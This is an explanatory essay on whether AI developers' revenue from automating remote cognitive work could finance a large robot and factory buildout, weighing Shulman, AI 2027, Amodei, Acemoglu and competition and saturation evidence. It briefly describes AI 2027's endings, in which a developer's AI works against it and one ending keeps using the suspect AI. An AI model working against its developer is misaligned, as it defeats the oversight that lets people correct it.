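# Could revenue from automated cognitive work pay for a mass buildout of robots?

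## What the claim says and the quantities it depends on

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and sell frontier AI models. In some forecasts of very fast industrial growth, they also finance a robot workforce. In these forecasts, AI first takes over remote work, meaning work a person can do entirely through a computer, such as programming, bookkeeping or drafting contracts. Employers pay many trillions of dollars a year for this work. If a good part of that money went to AI developers instead, they could spend it on a robot buildout, which means building robots and robot factories on a scale that could replace much human physical labour.

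Someone who accepts that the technology would work can still doubt that the revenue would pay for the robots. Customers might keep most of the financial gains from automation, and developers might spend most of their revenue on computing.

### Why cognitive work would come first

The claim depends on cognitive work being automated well before physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives several reasons to expect this order. Cognitive tasks are less wide-ranging, especially in key fields such as AI research. People who do them produce documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Tasks done entirely on a computer also avoid many of the practical difficulties of working in the physical world.

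Physical automation would then spread more slowly than cognitive automation, even after it worked. A developer can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, while Forethought expects that even perfect humanoid robots would take years to reach the millions. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. Todd writes in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that current robots are barely as dexterous as a toddler, though they are improving fast. One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects it to take ten to twenty years to go from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion robots in use.

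The gap might be much shorter than that. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. He points out that human operators have used remote manipulators for skilled physical work since the 1940s, so the machines have mainly lacked a cheap and competent controller. This is a good argument about AI that can do *all* remote work, but it is weaker for AI that can do half of it, because a system that handles most programming and paperwork may have little of that spatial skill even though its developer would already be earning revenue from it.

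On either account, there would be a period in which AI earns money from remote work while robots are still scarce. Someone has to pay for a robot, and for the factory that makes it, before the robot earns anything. AI developers would have a large new income at about the time this money is needed, which suggests that revenue from cognitive work could pay for physical automation. The length of the period matters as well as the yearly income, since ten years of revenue would buy many more robots than two years of it.

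### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production once robots can build more robots and factories without human labour. Forethought also uses the term for the period leading up to that point, and divides the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work while AI systems follow it through phones or other sensors and advise them in real time. Forethought guesses that more productive workers, better-run firms and an influx of former office workers could together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, autonomous robot factories, robots replace the human workers and a whole array of factories becomes able to reproduce itself. The number of robots might at first double in about a year, though another passage of the same Forethought note gives "a few years". In the third, nanotechnology,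 very small machines build a very wide range of structures. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill call this atomically precise manufacturing in a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?* Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even days.

The buildout probably needs outside money most between the first and second stages. AI-directed human labour requires few new machines, since a phone with a camera is enough to start. Fully automatic factories, once they exist, can use their own output to build more factories. In between, robots would be useful but rare, and as Binder notes, the machine tools needed to build more of them are also in short supply. Revenue from remote work would have to pay for the buildout during that period, but not for everything that follows.

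### Two meanings of "trillions in surplus"

A forecast that AI will generate trillions of dollars in surplus can refer to economic surplus or to surplus cash. Economic surplus is the whole gain from cheaper work, shared among customers, AI developers and their suppliers. Surplus cash is what an AI developer has left from its revenue after operating costs, including compute (the chips and data centres that train and run its models). A developer can buy robots with its surplus cash but not with its customers' savings.

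Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for bookkeeping, and a developer offers the same work for $20,000, of which $14,000 covers compute and other costs. The firm saves $80,000 and the developer keeps $6,000, so the economic surplus is $86,000, or a little more if the chip suppliers profit from their share of the costs. The developer's surplus cash is about 7% of the economic surplus. If costs then fall to $4,500 and a rival's entry brings the price down to $5,000, the economic surplus rises to $95,500, but the surplus cash falls to $500. Across a hundred million such jobs, the economic surplus would be around $9 trillion a year in both cases, but the developers' surplus cash would fall from $600 billion a year to $50 billion.

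(The bookkeeper complicates the sum. The saved pay is a full gain to society only if the bookkeeper finds other work of similar value; otherwise part of the firm's saving is a transfer from the bookkeeper to the firm. For the financing of robots this makes no difference.)

The firm might well spend its $80,000 on robots, in which case AI's customers would be paying for the buildout and the developers' revenue would be a poor guide to how fast it could go.

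The largest figure in circulation is Anthropic's. In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was preparing to tell investors that its total addressable market exceeded $30 trillion. A total addressable market is the annual revenue a company could theoretically collect if it captured its whole market, and Anthropic reportedly counted all the work that AI models could do (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’ is worth*). The figure is therefore close to a wage bill and measures neither kind of surplus. It leaves out how much of the work AI will actually do, how far the price will fall and what the work will cost to provide. For comparison, the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year (Dina 2026, *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic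 says more*).

### From pay to robots

Five quantities connect the pay for remote work with the money for robots:

**F = W × a × p × m × r**

F is the money AI developers spend each year on robots and the factories that make them. The numbers in the example below are round figures chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

| Quantity | Meaning | Illustrative value | Running result |
|---|---|---|---|
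| W | Yearly pay for remote work | $20 trillion | $20 trillion of pay |
| a | Share of that work AI takes over | 0.5 | $10 trillion of pay replaced |
| p | Capture share: developers' revenue per dollar of pay that AI replaces | 0.2 | $2 trillion of revenue |
| m | Surplus cash per dollar of revenue | 0.3 | $600 billion of surplus cash |
| r | Reinvestment share: part of surplus cash spent on robots and robot factories | 0.25 | $150 billion a year for robots |

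$150 billion would buy 5 million robots a year at $30,000 each, the price in one of Binder's calculations, or 1.5 million at $100,000 each, the price in Forethought's estimate. Both figures assume that none of the money has to be spent on new factories.

Five million a year is about 300 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, and close to what factories might be able to deliver. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027, but they assume that in such a boom capital "would essentially no longer be a constraint". The formula can be used to check that assumption, at least for capital from AI developers. In the example, money and factory capacity would run out at roughly the same point. With a much smaller F and no other funding, money would run out first.

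In this example, three quarters of a cent of every dollar that employers now pay for remote work is spent on robots. Because the quantities are multiplied together, moderately lower estimates for several of them greatly reduce the total. Halving a, p, m and r together cuts F to a sixteenth, about $9 billion, or some 310,000 robots. F could also be higher, though some factors have more room to rise than others. The share a can at most double from 0.5, but the capture share has no strict ceiling, since developers could also sell work that nobody would have paid a human to do. BlueDot's *Why are people building AI systems* describes a scenario in which AI companies capture almost half of current wages in developed countries, which would require both a and p to be high.

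The factors affect one another, so it is risky to choose an optimistic value for each one separately. A lower price reduces p but raises a, because AI becomes worth using for more tasks. If costs do not fall as fast as the price, m shrinks too. For example, lower prices on new models, together with contractual discounts, took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Higher usage more than made up for it. W has to be measured at today's wages, because AI that does remote work cheaply may push those wages down.

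### Reading the formula against company accounts

Revenue is the product of W, a and p, and developers report it in two ways that can give very different figures. Booked revenue is what a company has earned over a period under accounting rules. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a month of subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). The result was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. The company booked $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September, including $17 billion in the third quarter (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). Four quarters like the third would bring booked revenue to about $68 billion a year.

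These numbers are compatible, because revenue was rising and the run rate reflects only the latest weeks. Faster growth widens the gap. If a company's revenue doubles smoothly over a year and ends at a run rate of $100 billion, the company has booked about $72 billion in that year. If its revenue grew tenfold to the same run rate, it has booked about $39 billion. Booked revenue is the right input for working out what a developer could have spent on robots in a past year. A run rate can serve as a rough guess at revenue over the next twelve months, assuming the latest pace holds. It could be too low if growth continues, or too high, since customers who pay by usage can cut back quickly.

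Surplus cash is even harder to measure. For the first half of 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an operating loss of $693 million, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion that excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and $3.9 billion of cash from operations. On revenue of $16.3 billion, that makes m about −0.04, 0.10 or 0.24, all below the 0.3 in the example. Cash from operations is probably nearest to what the formula needs, although it doesn't subtract spending on long-lived equipment.

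A value of 0.3 is still within the range that valuation specialists consider for a mature business. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Aswath Damodaran of New York University treats a large market as only the first step in the case for AI as a business, and profitability as a separate step. He uses an after-tax operating margin of 30% for Anthropic, assuming it can charge premium prices, and 20% for the industry as a whole. Changing 0.3 to 0.2 in the example, with everything else unchanged, lowers the result from $150 billion a year to $100 billion.

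Developers choose the reinvestment share, r, and their margins don't determine it. A developer with spare cash may prefer to buy more compute instead of robots, and may have little choice if it has signed purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy compute in later years.

Those who expect automated cognitive work to pay for the robots think W and a will be so large that even small shares of the money will be enough. Sceptics reply that competition will hold down p, and spending on computing will hold down m and r, however much work AI does. Others think F matters little, because outside investors and governments would pay for robots if they expected a good return. Anthropic's history partly supports this view. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, far more than the surplus cash it had made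 from customers.

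## The case that automated cognitive work would pay for the robots

The fullest version of the case combines several people's ideas. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose picture of an economy run by AI has influenced many people in the field, explains why AI labour could earn so much and why robots would be a good investment. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how an AI developer might acquire robot factories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecasts when the revenue will arrive.

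### What AI labour could earn

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman observes that millions of skilled workers in the United States earn more than $100 an hour. An AI system could do such work for all 8,760 hours of the year, since it needs no sleep or holidays. At today's pay, that work would be worth $876,000, or "close to a million dollars".

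The hardware would cost far less. Shulman estimates that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, can perform about as much computation as a human brain. If software could turn that computation into skilled work, a $30,000 chip earning $100 an hour would have a payback time (how long a machine must work to earn back its cost) of 300 hours, or less than two weeks, ignoring electricity and other running costs. Shulman estimates a few weeks in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023). Even if a developer charged only $10 an hour, it would recover the price of the chip in about four months.

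Computing power has grown enormously before without bringing in revenue on this scale. Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. He thinks this is because computers could do only a narrow range of tasks. They replaced the people who once did arithmetic for a living, but a billion times more arithmetic was not worth a billion times as much, because the other things that businesses needed had not become more plentiful. People, by contrast, can do every kind of job, so doubling a country's workforce roughly doubles its output once buildings and equipment catch up. As AI becomes able to replace whole workers, Shulman expects each doubling of compute to at least double revenue.

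Ten doublings of compute, a 1,024-fold increase, would multiply revenue by 4 at the historical rate and by 1,024 at the rate Shulman expects. Revenue per unit of compute falls by about 43% with every doubling at the historical rate, but stays constant at Shulman's rate of one.

That is probably too optimistic for the period before robots arrive. The comparison with a growing workforce holds because extra people can construct buildings as well as design them. AI that did only remote work might produce ten times as many building designs, but these would be worth much less than ten times as much if there were no more builders than before. Until physical work could expand too, the true figure would more likely lie somewhere between one-fifth and one. (The same shortage of builders would make robots more valuable, so it doesn't count entirely against the case.)

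Shulman also said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the stronger the bottlenecks are, the more of the economic return comes late, when AI can do whole jobs, including the hardest parts. If so, the large revenue might arrive at about the same time as AI that can control a robot well, leaving developers little time to save money before they needed it.

### Why robots would be a good investment

Shulman expects AI to be used wherever the returns are highest. At first it would improve AI software, because a better program can run immediately on existing chips. A new chip design takes months to reach production and does nothing for old chips. Robots take longer still, but he expects that once cognitive work is abundant, hands to do physical work will be "probably the most scarce thing".

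He supports this with a rough calculation. A human factory worker can earn $50,000 a year. A robot as good as the best workers, running day and night, might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year. If the robot cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in two months if it produced $300,000 a year, or three months if it produced $200,000.

Robot makers were far too small to meet such demand when Shulman gave the interview. They produced hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year and had revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. Car makers produced more than 60 million cars a year and had revenue of over $2 trillion, so he proposes converting their factories. He estimates that if these factories produced the same total mass of machinery as they do now, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year, or about sixteen for every car. He cites the United States in the Second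 World War, when industry took several years to convert to military production without AI. Until enough robots were available, human workers directed by AI would do the physical work.

A billion robots at $50,000 each would cost $50 trillion. Shulman expects manufacturing to become cheaper, since most of a car maker's wage bill ultimately pays for skills that AI could supply, but even at $5,000 each the bill would be $5 trillion a year. The case is much stronger if developers only have to pay for the first few million robots. A million would cost $50 billion and, on Shulman's figures, produce that much value within months. Some of that would pay for materials and upkeep, but the owner could spend the rest on more robots. Before long, growth would probably be limited more by how fast factories could build robots than by the supply of money.

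### How a fictional developer gets its factories

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional leading AI developer, through two endings. They differ in how OpenBrain handles evidence that its AI is working against it and in who pays for the robots.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain goes back to an easier-to-monitor AI and then builds safer successors. By February 2028 the company is worth $10 trillion and starts converting car factories to make robots. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 suggests that buying and converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million a month by the middle of the year, counting autonomous vehicles and specialised factory equipment as well as humanoids. The scenario assumes one robot in place of each car, so it expects fewer robots from each factory than Shulman does. But it has the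 factories converted about five times as fast as in the Second World War, because AI directs every worker and chases every supplier. A million a month is 12 million a year, somewhat above Denain and Rivière's range for the end of 2030, although the scenario's total includes other machines.

The money for these factories comes mainly from OpenBrain's share value. According to a note in the scenario, the company could buy them with "a fraction of a percent" of its equity, or less than $100 billion. OpenBrain could give the factory owners new shares, or sell shares to investors and pay in cash. The owners, also according to the note, expect huge profits and are eager to form partnerships to get the new robot designs, so OpenBrain might not have to buy every factory. The government also backs the company.

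A developer can fund robots far more easily by issuing shares than from revenue. At the margin and reinvestment rate in the earlier example, it would need about $1.3 trillion of yearly revenue to spend $100 billion on robots. OpenBrain can raise the same amount by issuing new shares equal to 1% of its value, if investors remain enthusiastic.

OpenBrain's revenue is far below $1.3 trillion shortly before the buildout. In the scenario, it takes in $35 billion in 2026, less than its $40 billion compute bill. (Anthropic actually booked almost as much revenue in the first nine months of 2026.) By October 2027, OpenBrain has $191 billion a year in revenue and is valued at about $8 trillion, or 42 times its revenue. Investors would pay that price only if they expected much larger profits later. Revenue from remote work therefore matters in the scenario mostly because it helps to convince investors.

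In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect AI, and outside investors play a more direct part. In 2028 the United States and China, hurrying because of their military rivalry, create special economic zones where they waive many regulations and AI plans the construction. "Wall Street invests trillions of dollars", and high salaries and share packages attract people who have lost their jobs to AI. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to build more capacity.

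Kokotajlo gave a later account in a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours. He said that an "incredibly wealthy company" with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at cognitive work, would probably buy car factories or partner with them. It would want mining robots, construction robots and machine tools as well as humanoids, to build more factories. At first it would also pay millions of people to work in its zones under AI direction.

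Kokotajlo's "incredibly wealthy" could refer to revenue or to share value, and the difference would matter for paying those wages. Five million workers at $60,000 each would cost $300 billion a year. Some might accept shares, as they do in AI 2027, but most would presumably want cash.

### When the trillions might arrive

Amodei's forecast is the most direct support for the idea that developers' own revenue could be large enough to pay for the robots. On the Dwarkesh Podcast on 13 February 2026, he said he found it hard to see that there "won't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030". He seems to mean revenue for the whole AI industry, since he declined to give figures for Anthropic.

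Amodei also described the slowest path he finds plausible. In that scenario, revenue is in the low hundreds of billions of dollars in 2028, when developers achieve what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of AI systems that match the most capable people. Revenue then takes two more years to reach the trillions. It would have to roughly triple each year to grow from $300 billion to $3 trillion in that time. Amodei thinks growth of three to ten times a year might be possible even at that size, but he acknowledges that no company has ever done it.

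Amodei's evidence is mostly Anthropic's past growth. The company's revenue run rate had been growing about tenfold a year and was around $10 billion at the start of 2026. Another tenfold rise would bring it to $100 billion by the end of the year, and the $81 billion it reached by the end of October was slightly ahead of that pace. Amodei did not expect such growth to continue indefinitely and guessed that it would slow somewhat during 2026. But he thought existing methods were enough to bring in trillions of dollars, even if AI systems never learned on the job as human employees do.

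He was less sure how quickly customers would adopt the technology. A large company has to get a new AI product through legal and security checks, persuade its managers and plan how thousands of employees will use it. The trillions in revenue might therefore start arriving a year or two after the technical breakthrough, or possibly as late as five years after, though he doubted it would take that long. Fortune (2026) reported that this uncertainty was why he was spending more cautiously than some rivals. He said that if Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and its revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. A developer that worried about buying too much compute, which it already knows how to sell, would presumably be at least as careful about ordering robot factories years ahead.

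Amodei also gave a reason to think developers would keep some of the money. In his simplified model, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half trains new models. That leaves $50 billion, a third of revenue, before staff and other costs. He expects only three or four large developers to survive, because entering the market is expensive, and he thinks their models differ enough to prevent a race to the lowest price.

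Amodei pointed to the Cournot equilibrium to describe the effect of having so few firms. In this standard model, each firm chooses how much to sell and prices settle above cost. With *n* identical firms, the profit margin on each sale is 1/(*n* × *e*), where *e* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Three firms would have a margin of 33% if *e* is 1, and 17% if *e* is 2. Amodei's own simplified model has a margin of 67% on serving customers, which would require either AI models that differ greatly from one another or customers who care little about price.

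### The argument as numbered premises

Together these arguments give the following chain:

1. *AI takes over much remote work while robots are still scarce.* Shulman argues for this on the ground that software can improve and spread faster than hardware. AI 2027 depicts the same order.
2. *The work is worth far more than the compute needed to do it.* Shulman argues for this by comparing skilled wages with the price of a chip.
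3. *Developers receive trillions of dollars a year for the work.* Amodei argues for this from past growth and the likely speed of adoption. Shulman's estimate is for the whole computer industry, so part of that revenue would go to other companies.
4. *Much of the revenue is left after paying for compute.* Amodei argues for this with his simplified model, though he also expects the industry's yearly compute bill to reach several trillion dollars by 2028 or 2029. AI 2027 doesn't need the premise, because OpenBrain can pay with shares.
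5. *Robots and their factories quickly earn back their cost.* Shulman argues for this, but assumes that physical work keeps roughly its present value as robots become common.
6. *Developers spend a large part of their surplus cash on robots.* This is an assumption. Kokotajlo considers it probable for a very wealthy company, and AI 2027 shows OpenBrain buying factories with its shares, but neither explains why surplus cash would go there rather than into more compute.
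7. *The first robots and factories are enough to start growth that pays for itself.* AI 2027 argues that a robot economy could double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less time than that. It assumes that OpenBrain can afford a large enough start.

The least secure assumption is that developers would spend their money on robots. A short payback time gives somebody a reason to buy robots, but a developer could sell its AI to manufacturers and let them buy the machines. Binder, for instance, expects a wider investment boom. A developer might still prefer to own the factories if it wanted to keep its robot designs secret or feared that a rival would build up an industrial lead. Kokotajlo expects such rivalry to create strong commercial and military pressure.

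Shulman's figures also suggest that developers would buy chips before robots, because a chip would earn back its cost in weeks and a robot would take months. Robots would become the better purchase once developers could no longer get enough chips, or once the value of extra cognitive work had fallen far enough. That fall in value would also reduce what developers earned from each chip.

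## The case that developers would have little money left to invest

Even if AI takes over a good deal of remote work, developers might not have much money left for robots. Their markets might become saturated, firms might adopt AI slowly, and laid-off workers might cut their spending, all of which would reduce developers' revenue. Competition might also reduce revenue by forcing developers to lower prices and pass most of the gains to customers. It also forces them to keep spending on better models, which reduces their surplus cash but not their revenue.

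### Saturation

Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve. They grow slowly, then quickly, then level off once most people who want the product have it. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes how this could happen to frontier AI. Developers would run out of easy technical improvements, and customers would finish adopting their products. Revenue would then go from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50%, and finally to growing by 20–30%, like that of today's mature technology giants.

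OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of just over $100 billion in August 2026. If it doubled in the next year, grew by 50% the year after and then by 25% in each of the following two, it would reach about $470 billion in 2030. If it instead kept tripling every year, it would reach about $8 trillion by then. With the margin and reinvestment share from the earlier example, $470 billion of revenue would leave about $35 billion a year for robots, enough to buy a little over a million at $30,000 each. That is far more than manufacturers make today, but only a small start for a robot economy.

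AI revenue has so far looked like a series of stacked S-curves. GPT-3 earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then raised the company's run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, set off another jump after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, though growth seems to have slowed again during 2026. You and Bye ask how many such jumps remain. Agents that complete large projects could bring one, and agents that do most white-collar work could bring another.

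Much depends on whether revenue has grown because more customers are taking up abilities AI already has (diffusion) or because models are gaining new ones (progress). Diffusion slows after a few years, while progress can continue as long as research keeps succeeding. Fast growth can continue if each new ability starts its own round of diffusion. But if customers adopt AI only once, as a general tool, better models will add less and less revenue.

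There is some evidence both that smarter models no longer add much for some uses and that they open new markets. Amodei acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a smarter chatbot no longer helps the average consumer much. He sees this as a limit of chatbots and expects better models to keep opening up uses that were impossible a few months earlier. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied purchases through Microsoft's cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace where software makers buy access to many models. Customers chose models close to the frontier for programming but much weaker ones for translation and role-play, so models may already be good enough for those two uses. New versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mostly took demand from older versions. But Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users without immediately drawing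 them from other models, as one would expect if new models open new markets. These data end in 2025, before most of the boom in coding agents.

### Competition

Developers may struggle to charge much even for very valuable work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a firm can change its AI supplier by editing a setting, whereas people stay on a social network because their friends are there. Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone with suitable computers can download and run. In May 2026 the most-used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million tokens of output (tokens are the fragments of text that developers bill for), compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6.

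Competition limits what a developer can charge. Suppose an insurer pays $60,000 a year to have claims processed, and developer A has a model that can do the work with $3,000 of compute. With no rival, A could charge almost $60,000. If developer B has an equally good model with the same costs, each can undercut the other until the price is close to $3,000. If B's model instead makes mistakes that cost the insurer $5,000 a year to correct, choosing B would cost the insurer at least $8,000 in total, because B can't charge less than $3,000 without losing money. A can then charge just under $8,000.

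| Developer B's model | A's price | Insurer saves | A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | about $60,000 | almost nothing | about $57,000 |
| Equally good | about $3,000 | about $57,000 | almost nothing |
| Slightly worse | about $8,000 | about $52,000 | about $5,000 |

The economic surplus is $57,000 in every row. With a rival in the market, A's profit depends on how much better its model is than B's, and hardly at all on how much the work is worth. If AI could do work worth ten times as much, A would earn no more unless its lead over B also grew.

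A competitor can hold down a developer's prices without making any sales. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models limit what other developers can charge even if few customers switch. Open-weight models tend to stay cheap because many companies can host them. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 hosts for some of them.

To keep its $5,000, A has to stay ahead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think this will push developers to put every dollar of profit into the next training run. They compare developers with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent its earnings from it on staying ahead and needed rescuing by 1980. Amodei described the same pressure on the Dwarkesh Podcast: "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to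 run, for a profit of $2 billion, while the company spends $10 billion training its successor. This spending doesn't reduce revenue, but it can use up all the surplus cash. Amodei expects training spending to level off eventually, because it can't outgrow the economy forever. The timing matters a great deal for robots, because a developer that is still multiplying its training budget each year has little left for factories.

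Cloud marketplaces take a share of developers' revenue as well. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through these marketplaces, whose fees absorbed about 16% of those sales. Developers may also lose customers who build their own AI. Peterson gives the example of Figure, a humanoid robot maker that needed models designed for robots and found OpenAI's remit too broad.

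So far, however, the best models have kept a considerable premium. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models supplied less than 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, even though they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Customers evidently pay for something that benchmarks don't capture, perhaps reliability. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) also found no steady decline in the prices of flagship models, while the cheapest class of models halved in price about every 1.1 years.

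The premium may be getting harder to defend. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reports that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released cheaper competing models within eight days in July 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites evidence that American firms are moving work to Chinese models. It also cites one programmer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. On OpenRouter, the leading model usually kept its place for only a few months. If the premium moves from one developer to another, the industry could still earn enough to pay for robots, but each developer's income would be unsteady, making it harder to plan factories that take years to pay off.

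Lower prices could also increase revenue, but only if usage grew by proportionally more than prices fell. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that tracks business expenses, showing that corporate spending on AI rose as prices fell. But models were improving at the same time, so cheaper tokens may explain only part of the rise. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%, which would leave revenue almost unchanged. Even that estimate may be too high for the whole market, because they measured demand at individual hosts, which can take customers from one another. In *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. Neither estimate captures the effect of firms redesigning their work around cheap AI over several years, so the long-run response could be much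 larger.

Higher usage doesn't necessarily keep surplus cash from falling, though. Suppose A cuts its price from $8,000 to $4,000 and the insurer buys twice as much. Revenue is still $8,000, but compute costs rise from $3,000 to $6,000, so A keeps $2,000 instead of $5,000.

### Slow adoption and weak demand

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the way most organisations work holds them back, and that a more intelligent model does little to change that. A tax authority could use AI to find suspicious returns today, but officials would still have to justify each decision legally and deal with appeals. Earlier software had the same problem. The United States spent $27 billion from 2009 onwards to digitise hospital records, and more than a decade later doctors were spending about half their day filling them in. According to The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising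 generative AI adoption*, generative AI was involved in only 5.7% of American work hours by mid-2025, mostly for individual tasks.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, has the best-known small estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He concludes that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. The figure falls below 0.53% once he allows for tasks that are hard for AI to learn because success depends on context and is difficult to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that in June 2026 Acemoglu still expected about 0.55%, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising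 by 1% or 1.5%.

In the earlier example, AI automated half of remote work and developers spent $150 billion a year on robots. If AI automated only 5%, they would spend $15 billion a year. Acemoglu's 5% refers to all tasks, so the share of remote work would be higher, but even at 15%, developers would spend only $45 billion a year.

The low share of tasks matters more for AI revenue than the low productivity gain. If AI did 5% of the economy's work at 90% of the old cost, productivity would rise by only about 0.5%, but AI suppliers would receive 4.5% of the economy's spending on production. Competition makes such high prices unlikely, but a forecast of slow growth doesn't by itself imply low AI revenue.

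Acemoglu's estimate also assumes that AI remains fairly close to its current abilities. He first published it in 2024, before coding agents were in wide use, and drew on earlier studies of what AI could do. He told Fortune that for huge gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI", meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, which he doubts is near. The forecasts of a robot buildout assume roughly that kind of AI. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how capable AI will become, and his estimate is poor evidence about what developers would earn from such AI.

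The same reply doesn't work against the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who expects AI to keep improving very quickly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", the steps that hold back the rest of production, will delay the large gains until AI has taken over the vast majority of them. A drug company with unlimited AI researchers still has to test its drugs on patients and manufacture them. If research becomes free, the company saves its research spending, but the other steps are as slow as before. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to this idea, and cites a projection from a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti that output will be only 4% higher by 2040.

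Weak links would limit developers' revenue less directly than they limit growth. An employer can pay a developer for AI to replace its office staff even if it produces nothing more as a result. But extra cognitive work loses value when other steps limit production, as extra architectural designs do when builders are scarce. Developers could therefore have less money for robots just when robots were most useful.

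In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee warns that even robots that work well can spread slowly. When he saw Starship's pavement delivery robots six years earlier, they seemed ready to appear everywhere, but they are still uncommon, and he suspects that upkeep and thin margins are part of the reason. Such poor returns would lower the reinvestment share, however much cash developers had. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, replies that companies will work hardest to automate the jobs that are bottlenecks in very profitable production, such as making AI chips.

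Mass layoffs could also weaken demand. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms whose workers are also their customers. Suppose AI can do for $30 a task that a worker is paid $100 to do. The firm that automates saves $70. The worker it replaces recovers only 30% of the lost income and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only $3.50 of that loss, so it goes ahead. In a market with many firms, each automates about twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

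This partly helps AI developers, because the firms in the model buy more AI than is good for the firms themselves. Developers would lose revenue only if falling sales made their customers cut production, which can't happen in the basic model because it holds output fixed.

In February 2026, the financial research firm Citrini Research described a more extreme version in which layoffs lead to mortgage defaults and a stock market crash. The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that cheaper production lowers prices, so people can afford more, and that owners spend, invest or pay tax on their profits (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that spending by owners replaces some of the lost demand but doesn't fully remove the incentive to automate too much. A robot buildout would itself be such spending, since developers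 would pay factories, suppliers and construction workers.

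## The case that outside investors and governments would pay instead

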